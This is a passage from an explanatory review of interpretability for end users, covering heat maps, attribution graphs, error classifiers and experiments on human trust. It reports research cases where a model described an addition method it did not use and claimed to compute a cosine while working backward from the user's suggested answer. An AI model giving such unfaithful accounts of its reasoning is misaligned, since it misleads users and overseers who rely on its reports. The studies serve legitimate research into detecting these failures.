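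where θ is the angle between the two vectors. In a comparison of every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the cosine was never zero and averaged 0.59. If a model mislabels a dog as a cat, the map for its answer will therefore contain a weaker copy of the map for the right answer. The user sees the animal highlighted in both cases and learns little from it.

Bilgiç and colleagues address this by removing from the word's vector the directions it shares with a list of related concepts. They measured how well the map's strength distinguished objects in the photograph from absent ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With one of their lists, the average score rose from 70.7 to 75.5.

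The researchers then showed heat maps to 200 people without revealing the word behind each map. The people had to say which class the model was focusing on, choosing between two objects in the photograph and "none of them". With the corrected maps, they answered more accurately and confidently, and they rated the maps higher once they learned the answer. Nobody had to decide whether a model's prediction was right. A map that faded when the label didn't fit would be a useful sign of error, but an experiment would have to show that users notice the fading and act on it.

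Pafla and colleagues did ask people to judge answers, though with heat maps over text instead of images. Their 136 participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to questions about short passages. Some participants saw highlights on the 15 words that had most influenced the answer of the language model BERT, according to either integrated gradients or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. On the same set of questions, people judged 80.8% of answers correctly with integrated gradients, 72.5% with layer-wise relevance propagation, and 79.2% with no explanation. The differences weren't significant, and with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

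The highlighting may also have had little to add, because everyone could read the passage and look for the answer. Even so, participants across all the groups, including those who read written explanations, accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Highlighting words didn't reliably get people to check the passage and find the errors.

Participants found the integrated-gradients maps the least helpful and spent longer on them than on highlights made by people, but the group shown these maps scored highest. Pafla and colleagues speculate that a confusing map made people read the passage more carefully. Across the study, people who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.38), although distrust is an advantage on a test where half the answers are wrong. The researchers advise designers to offer these maps as aids for navigating long texts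 and not to call them explanations.

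## Attribution graphs in language models

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that were active while a language model chose one word, with arrows showing how they affected one another and that word. Researchers draw these graphs to show the steps between the model's input and its answer, which highlighted words don't show. The diagram that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a simplified example.

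### Making a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas diagram. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each word. Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It was trained to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs while keeping few features active at once. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average word or piece of a word.

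The researchers then run the stand-in on a single prompt. Wherever its output differs from the real layer's, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the real model's attention and hold it fixed. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model for that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

Fixing the attention makes the effects simple to calculate. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t,

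> direct effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of the direct effects on it from earlier features, error nodes and the words of the prompt. If that sum passes a threshold, t becomes active. Each direct effect is an arrow in the graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the unimportant ones. It rescales the arrows into each feature so that their sizes add up to 1, multiplies the sizes along every path from a feature to the answer, and adds up the results. It then removes the features with low totals. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows.

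People do most of the remaining work. They label each feature based on the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely, then group features that do the same job. For example, when the model had to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers combined the three into one box in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none covered all the cases they needed.

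The arrows come from the stand-in model, so the diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model. Researchers test it as they tested the Texas step, by changing groups of features in the real model and checking whether later features and the answer change as expected from the arrows.

### What the graph for 36 + 59 tells a user

Ameisen and colleagues used this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows separate paths for the calculation. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another works out the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

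Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph shows no such procedure, and its features were the same when the researchers redrew it for the longer conversation. Their explanation is that the model learned to add in one way and learned to describe addition in another, by imitating explanations written by people who carry the 1.

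The model's explanation of its method is therefore false, but it is an excellent way to check the answer. Anyone who can add can confirm that 6 + 9 is 15 and that 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, which proves that 95 is right. The graph is a weaker check. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 do point to 95, since the next candidate, 85, is further away. But if the model had estimated 86, the same method would have given 85, and the graph would have looked just as orderly, with a rough size and a last digit combining to give an answer. To notice the mistake, users would have to estimate the sum themselves, which is little easier than adding the numbers.

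The graph is more useful for predicting the kinds of mistakes the model might make. If the last-digit path fails, the answer should be about the right size but end in the wrong digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the estimate. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92. They warn against reading too much into such numbers. A developer could investigate further, but this doesn't help a user who wants to know whether 95 is right.

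### When the path bears on the answer

Some paths do give a reason to doubt an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about anyone of that name and declined to answer. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered. When the researchers strengthened those familiarity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

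This mechanism can also fail when researchers don't intervene. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal, even though the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote.

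A user who could see this would have a reason to check the title, even without knowing Karpathy's work. But the same features are active when the model is right about Jordan, so a sign that the name is familiar is not a warning by itself. A useful warning would need to distinguish a familiar name from a known fact, perhaps by how strongly the features respond. Lindsey and colleagues studied a handful of prompts and did not measure how often each pattern occurs with right and wrong answers, as the odds test requires. Their account is also incomplete, since they had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

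A standard graph also omits the crucial event in the Karpathy case, because it shows only active features and the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the team found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which a user with only one graph could not do.

The warning was clearer on a problem that required a cosine the model couldn't calculate. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had worked this out, but the graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning led to the new one. On a problem it could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

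Users can understand that warning without knowing trigonometry. If the answer came from the user's own guess, it is as likely to be right as the guess was. The written reasoning hides this, so in this example the internal explanation provides useful information that a reader of the text would miss. However, the researchers already had a clear idea of what they would find, and they point out that an auditor without one would have a harder job.

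Evidence about a path can support a good answer, but it can also count against one. In one medical case, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph showed a path from the pregnancy and symptoms to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never mentioned, and then to visual disturbances. A doctor could follow and approve each step. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model chose to ask about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues consider this an excellent question, but the features for acute coronary syndrome, which contributed to it, received only weak input from the listed symptoms, so a doctor who rejected every suggestion with a doubtful path would have rejected it.

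### Programs that find errors in graphs

Single cases can't show how often a graph would reveal a mistake. To measure this, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used a program to analyze the graphs, thousands of arrows at a time. They replaced the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with transcoders and made a graph for each step of its written solutions. They then reduced each graph to numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely the arrows connected them. They trained a classifier to predict errors from these numbers, using steps already marked right or wrong.

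*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did the same for lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B, an even smaller model. Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how many right steps the graph classifier flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

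| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier | Right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| True-or-false logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| School word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% |
| Python code | 51.4% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
| Java code | 57.5% | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| C++ code | 59.1% | 72.2% | 80.5% |

The graphs contain information about errors, and on every task the classifier found more of it than methods that used the model's confidence or simpler summaries of its activations. But the classifier is useful as a warning to users only for arithmetic. At the setting in the last column, a flag multiplies the odds that an arithmetic step is wrong by about 2.6, but for a word problem the figure is about 1.2, which is close to no information. On the logic task only 0.2% of the steps were wrong, so out of 1,000 steps the classifier would flag about 790 correct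 steps to catch the two errors.

The advantage over simpler methods may also be smaller than it looks. Zhao and colleagues' ordinary probes on the model's activations scored between 53% and 56%, barely better than guessing. But other researchers' probes have detected arithmetic errors in small models, so better probes might have narrowed the gap.

A classifier analyzed these graphs without the feature labels a person would use, so it could not detect, for example, that the model had divided the user's guess by 5. On arithmetic, the measures of how features connect, which are the part of the data that most resembles a path, mattered least. Removing them lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the measures of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 88.3%. If a product used this method, the user would see an error score, which is an internal reading rather than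 a path explanation.

The classifiers also need training on each task they are used for. One that Zhao and colleagues trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 45.8% on logic, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance. Java and C++ classifiers trained by He and colleagues scored only 55.4% and 53.2% on Python, although their paper describes the transfer between programming languages as robust. If a program can't find a pattern that wrong steps share across tasks, a person is unlikely to learn a general rule for spotting them.

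In one follow-up, Zhao and colleagues did interpret a graph. The model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After correctly adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a multiplication feature that had activated too early. When they switched that feature off, the model did the addition first and got the right answer. "The model started multiplying too soon" is a faithful explanation that anyone who knows the order of operations can use to judge the step, but the same person could also see the mistake in the written solution.

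Attribution graphs may also differ between correct and hallucinated answers about images. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers by a small model and reports average differences in measures such as path length. Average differences can still be too small to help much in judging a single answer. Zhao and colleagues consider their own method too computationally demanding for everyday checking.

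### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph explains only part of a model's computation. Without error corrections, the largest stand-in for a small 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next word only half of the time, on a test that left out easy words. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error in reproducing the MLP layers was 21.7%. Error nodes correct the output without explaining the missing computation. When someone asked for malicious software in mixed capital and small letters, almost all the graph's nodes for that part of the prompt were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

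Pruning an attribution graph makes it smaller but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness by the share of input to a graph's important features that comes from other features rather than from errors or pruned parts. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default version with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58. Even 27 nodes is a lot for a casual reader, and that version is missing over 40% of the input by this measure.

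Attribution graphs sometimes omit what a user most wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model determined which option was correct. That step happened in the attention layers, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

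Experiments on the real model support the graph's arrows, within limits. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers, and kept the one with the largest effect. These tests show that a group matters in roughly the way the diagram suggests, but they are a lenient test of the individual steps.

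Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A product that attached a graph to every answer would therefore usually show nothing helpful, even to users as skilled as these researchers. The graphs might also mislead users. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research.

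### Whether the same path comes back

Users could learn to recognize a sound path only if sound paths for a task resembled one another and differed from the paths for other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both conditions on five small models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they identified the 10% of the network that contributed most to the answer, which they call the example's circuit. They then collected the parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits.

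When the parts were large, such as whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent but hardly specific to a task. In the median case, common parts made up 88.6% of an example's circuit. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. When the parts were single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's, but common neurons made up only 3.9% of an example's circuit. A user would therefore see nearly the same path for every task if the parts were large, and a largely new path for every question if they were single neurons.

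A second method of finding the important parts gave similar overall results (78.4%, 5.4 points and 4.5%) but picked out different circuits. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' circuits of large parts for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The path found therefore depended more on the researcher's choice of method than on the task.

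These circuits consist of layers, attention heads and neurons, not the features in an attribution graph, and Li and Subramani have only preliminary evidence that features do no better. An observation by Ameisen and colleagues supports this. They collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve, although a person would label many of the features involved "say 'during'". Grouping similar features by hand hides some of this variation, which makes diagrams easier to compare but also makes the model look more regular than it is.

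### Automatic labels

Someone has to do that grouping for every new prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that this takes one to two researcher-hours for a full graph, which is far too long for everyday questions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take images, but still relies on human experts for the final diagram.

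Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to group features automatically. It describes each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes, then sorts the descriptions into named groups and refines them. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. To compare these groups with human ones, they had an AI judge read a group's description and pick out the texts that activate its features. The judge was right 82% of the time for human groups and 82% to 84% for automatic ones.

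The program also found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the model has to work out a state or country before naming its capital. This labeling is impressive but gives a user little help in judging the answer. The model got some of these questions wrong, and unless there were very few wrong answers, nearly all of them had a labeled middle step, since only three graphs lacked one. Strengthening the middle step made the right capital more likely whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. A path from Dallas to Texas shows that the model identified the state, but the user still has to know the capital to judge the answer.

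In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use a language model only to write a few related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Fixed rules then group features by the words they activate on. To test the groups, the researchers took questions about cities in the 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state, city and capital, and strengthened those for Texas, Dallas and Austin. The model changed its answer to Austin for 40 states with the automatic groups for the Dallas graph, 38 with a person's groups for that graph, and none with random features. On other subjects, the method's success rate ranged from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

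Programs can now do much of the routine labeling for simple factual questions at low cost, but they do worse where details matter. Patel and colleagues found the programs' labels too coarse to capture how a model does arithmetic, so general labels about numbers would probably hide the two paths behind 36 + 59. Human experts struggle with details too. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They corrected the mistake only because they could check every two-digit addition, and no such complete check exists for a medical question.

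Finding graphs worth reading takes further work. Patel and colleagues labeled 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another language model select the ten most interesting. The researchers looked at these and found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. This suggests the model was already representing the name of a river. The graph is evidence about how the model produced the word, but a reader can't use it to check whether the highway follows that river.

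The software is no longer only for specialists. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets developers and "end users" make graphs through Neuronpedia, a website with a graphical interface. None of these papers reports an experiment in which people used a graph to decide whether a model's answer was right. Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by changing the model, Patel and colleagues relied mainly on an AI judge, and Zhao and colleagues used a classifier.

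## How much of a model's internals people can take in

If people can't use an attribution graph to judge an answer, the reason may be that the graph leaves out so much. Some models are simple enough that their entire calculation fits on one line, so showing it gives a complete and faithful explanation. Experiments with these models test whether people can use such an explanation.

### Pricing apartments with the model in full view

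In four experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked participants to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Most participants had help from a model, which in its simplest version used two facts about each apartment:

> predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

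Another version added six facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw how the numbers added up to the price (the clear model), and others saw only the predicted price (the hidden model). Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and every group saw the same predictions for all but one apartment. Differences in behavior could therefore be attributed to the display.

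The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments with their true prices, people with a model worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the model predicts $1,516,000, which is far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are.

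People who saw the clear two-fact model were best at forward prediction. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-fact model, even though they would have done better on average by accepting its prices unchanged. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's workings corrected its price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth gave the same results, so New York's unusual prices weren't the cause. Clearer steps also didn't make failures easier to predict in Hu and colleagues' modular networks.

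The flaw was visible throughout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found it by looking at the model's numbers and chose the unusual apartments to exploit it. But the explanation for every apartment includes $350,000 per bathroom, like "because of the water" in the grebe example. Readers can recognize that figure as a warning only if they also notice that this apartment has a single bedroom.

### Why people who saw more corrected less

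Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload was one cause, with the model's numbers distracting people from the odd apartment. They suggest that another was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People with the clear model could predict its inflated price, and that prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with the hidden model seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price.

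In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned about the model. They later saw their own first estimate next to the model's price, and the clear model no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to predict the model's price. The clear group again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on those predictions can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a red note that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the clear and hidden groups among them did not differ significantly.

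The researchers take this as support for overload, which fits the result. But the clear two-fact model had only three numbers to take in, and the eight-fact version had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes, although overload should have made them catch fewer. In the first two experiments, though, people who saw the model use all eight facts were the worst at predicting its output and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. Alternatively, a visible sum may make a price look justified. The red note would counteract that as well, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

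Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks for them. Their experiments give some support to the first two recommendations but didn't test the third. The red note described the apartment rather than explaining the model, and a program could produce it without looking inside the model.

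### Seeing inside or trying things out

People can also learn how a model behaves by changing its inputs and watching its outputs. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, compared this with showing people the model's inner workings. Their 199 participants studied a linear model that sorted graduate school applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

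A "white-box" display used a bar chart to show how much each attribute, such as a test score, added to the total, and where the cut-offs lay. A "black-box" display showed only the applicant's attributes and the decision. Each display had an interactive version, in which people could change the attributes and see the new decision, and a static version with fixed profiles. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

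Participants then answered 12 questions about the model, such as which of two higher test scores would help an applicant more. The researchers hid the names of some attributes so people couldn't answer from what they already believed about admissions. The control group got about 4.6 questions right. The table shows how the other groups differed from it.

| Display | Extra questions right | Extra minutes | Change in trust (7-point scale) |
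|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, interactive | 2.87 | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| Black-box, interactive | 2.31 | 5.2 | 0.24 |
| White-box, static | 1.34 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Black-box, static | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

Seeing the model's inner workings raised people's scores by about one question, and being able to change the inputs raised them by about two, although the difference between these gains could be due to chance. The white-box displays improved people's scores without making them feel that they understood the model better. Rong and colleagues' review had found roughly the opposite pattern. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart may have made people aware of how complicated the model was.

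None of the displays changed trust by a statistically significant amount. Some participants objected to automated admissions itself, including one who was "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision." Unchanged trust is not necessarily a failure, because better understanding should lower trust in a bad model. But the experiment can't show whether trust became better calibrated. Participants answered questions about what the model would do, and the applicants were invented, so there were no true outcomes to check the model's decisions against.

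### Faith in numbers

People may also trust a model's internals because they look technical. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) studied this in people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross dangerous terrain to fetch food for stranded explorers. One robot gave reasons in words, like the rationales in the Frogger studies. Another only described its actions, and the third displayed the numbers that determined its moves.

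These numbers, called Q-values, are the program's learned estimates of how well each possible action will turn out in a given situation. The program always takes the action with the highest one. So the display showed part of the program's internal workings, while the worded reasons were post-hoc rationales. But the Q-values show only which move the program rated higher, not what about the boulders made that move better.

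People with and without AI training both had what Ehsan and colleagues call unwarranted faith in numbers, but for different reasons. In the lecture slides *Explainable AI*, Lahaye (2024) quotes a participant without AI training who couldn't understand the robot's output and so "deemed it to be intelligent." A participant with AI training didn't understand the method either, but "could see that it was using some mathematical calculations." Another thought the numbers would be useful if something went wrong. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), the researchers concluded that people with AI training saw diagnostic value in the numbers "even when their meaning was unclear." People with AI training were also more likely than those without it to trust the numbers too much.

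All three robots followed the same route and reached the food, so participants had no wrong action to accept or reject. The study therefore measures impressions, not calibrated trust. The numerical robot in the first Frogger study was unpopular, so people may dislike an explanation and still be impressed by it. This is a reason for caution about showing users a model's activations. If people take unreadable numbers as a sign of intelligence, the numbers will raise their trust in right and wrong answers alike.

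### What it costs to check

People who ignore an explanation may simply have decided that it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that users weigh the options, even if not consciously. They can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. A simplified version of the rule for checking is

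> check if P(answer is wrong) × value of correcting it > effort of checking

An explanation helps people when it greatly reduces the effort of judging a model's output. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, they gain nothing from it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right four times out of five. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

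The researchers also wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"). The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people accepted more wrong answers with it, about as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

In one study, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than 1 cent. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these mazes, so catching its mistakes was worth at most about 12 cents per maze on average with the larger bonus and a quarter of a cent with the smaller one. In the last study, people chose between working with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and also having the explanation for less pay. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones,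 and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

These results show that whether a good explanation is useful can depend on how it is presented. An attribution graph with dozens of labeled features is more like the list of directions than the highlighted path. But the maze is an unusually favorable case, because a path through a wall appeared with every wrong answer and no right one. People could also verify the explanations, as in Fok and Weld's maze example, and the explanations didn't come from a real model's internals. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide such ideal explanations.

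The effort account therefore helps predict when people will examine an explanation, but not whether they will learn from it. It only partly fits the apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, which gave them little reason to examine the model's arithmetic. But participants who couldn't see the model's internals got the same fee and corrected its worst mistake more, so the fee can't explain why those who saw the internals corrected it less.

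### When explanations carry no information

An explanation's mere presence may affect people who don't examine it closely. Ehsan and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but give no reasons, increased trust in AI systems.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on forecasts of a household's electricity use, and includes a placebic control. Well-written summaries of how much each input had contributed to a forecast didn't improve judges' accuracy on any of the five tasks. When judges estimated how far off a forecast was, 41.7% of their judgments were right with the figures alone and 39.2% with the written explanation added. The explanations did raise judges' confidence, and the placebic control indicated that this came from the presence of text and not from its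 content. When the forecasting model received inputs unlike its training data, the explanations seemed to make judges worse at recognizing unreliable forecasts.

However, the judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, used in place of human readers. People might respond differently, so the experiments are better treated as a prediction about people than as evidence about them.

A poor explanation can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people 40 photographs that a simulated system had labeled as cats or dogs. The system was right 95% of the time for some participants and 70% for others. Some saw highlights on relevant features such as ears and snouts, some saw highlights mostly on the background or patches of fur, and some saw none. The irrelevant highlights made people significantly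 underestimate the system's accuracy, even though anyone could tell from the photographs whether the labels were right.

A network may be accurate for reasons that people wouldn't recognize. Nourani and colleagues' result suggests that a faithful heat map of such a network would make people trust it too little. People can see that the trees behind a dog don't make it a dog, but they can't check a Q-value or a fluent paragraph about electricity use in the same way, which may be why they trusted numbers and placebic text. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly.

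### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers can also tell users in advance where a model is likely to fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 418 people in the UK who judged an AI system for detecting skin cancer. Each person saw 15 photographs of skin lesions, each shown with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a heat map, and a reliability score. The reliability score is an internal reading, based on comparing the network's activations for the photograph with those for its training images.

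Before participants started, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident examples, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly alter the prediction. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers also divided participants among five sets of photographs, on which the AI's performance varied.

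The experiment doesn't show that warning people about the limitation changed their trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was about 0.06 higher in the fifth group, which received the warning, than in the group without examples, but the fifth group had also seen examples. People who saw one example of each kind without the warning gave ratings only about 0.02 lower than the fifth group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

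Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than what they had learned from the introductions beforehand. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance on that person's photographs. For trust ratings, the set of photographs explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introductions another 3%. But much of the photographs' effect could arise even if nobody noticed how well the AI was doing. Suppose two people both report 70% trust, but the AI was right on 70% of the first person's photographs and 50% of the second's. Only the first person looks well calibrated. The set of photographs explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves and the introductions another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

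The study found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though the researchers couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how it changed over time. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because participants never learned the true diagnoses, and people in Jones and colleagues' chatbot experiment also struggled without feedback. The researchers compared ratings with the AI's performance on a whole set of cases, so their analysis doesn't show whether people trusted its right predictions more than its wrong ones, even when they saw a reliability score.

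### Which results depend on expertise

Knowing about AI seems to do little to keep people from misreading a model's internals. Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without AI training put too much faith in numbers, and those with training did so more. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people with more technical experience trusted the algorithm more and rated their own understanding higher, but they didn't answer more questions correctly. In the skin-lesion study, scores on a test of AI knowledge didn't predict trust, but a general inclination to trust AI did. The knowledge test had only five questions and low reliability, so the study could have missed a real effect.

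In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly than people without one. The researchers found no evidence that a display's benefit depended on education or technical experience, but with 199 participants, their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference. Most participants knew little or nothing about algorithms, so the result doesn't extend to specialists.

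The apartment and maze experiments didn't compare experts with beginners. Solving a maze takes no special knowledge, but pricing an apartment does, and catching the model's worst mistakes required knowledge of apartments rather than AI. A real estate agent might have immediately questioned the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, whether or not the model's numbers were visible. Ventura and colleagues did measure how much people knew about the signs of skin cancer, and it didn't predict their trust, but everyone had received a short lesson on those signs before judging any photographs.

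## Readings of a chatbot's internal state shown to users

Designers can avoid overloading users by showing only a few readings of a model's internal state, such as a score of 60% for flattery, instead of its internal path. Users can take in such a number in a second, and a chat window can update it with every message.

### Turning activations into a score

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a score for empathy by comparing a model's activations during opposite kinds of behavior. They began with five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and genuine care, and the other asked for detachment, "focusing only on facts". The model answered 40 questions under every prompt, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job, which gave 400 responses. A second language model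 rated these, and the researchers dropped the ones that didn't show the intended trait. They then averaged the activations for each kind of response and subtracted:

> v = average for empathetic responses − average for unempathetic responses

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. The score for a new activation a measures how far it extends in that direction:

> score = (a · v) / |v|²

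Here a · v means multiplying the matching numbers in a and v and adding the results, and |v|² is the same calculation with v and itself. Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages of (5, 3) for empathetic responses and (1, 1) for unempathetic ones. Then v is (4, 2) and |v|² is 16 + 4 = 20. A new activation of (2, 1) scores (2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.5.

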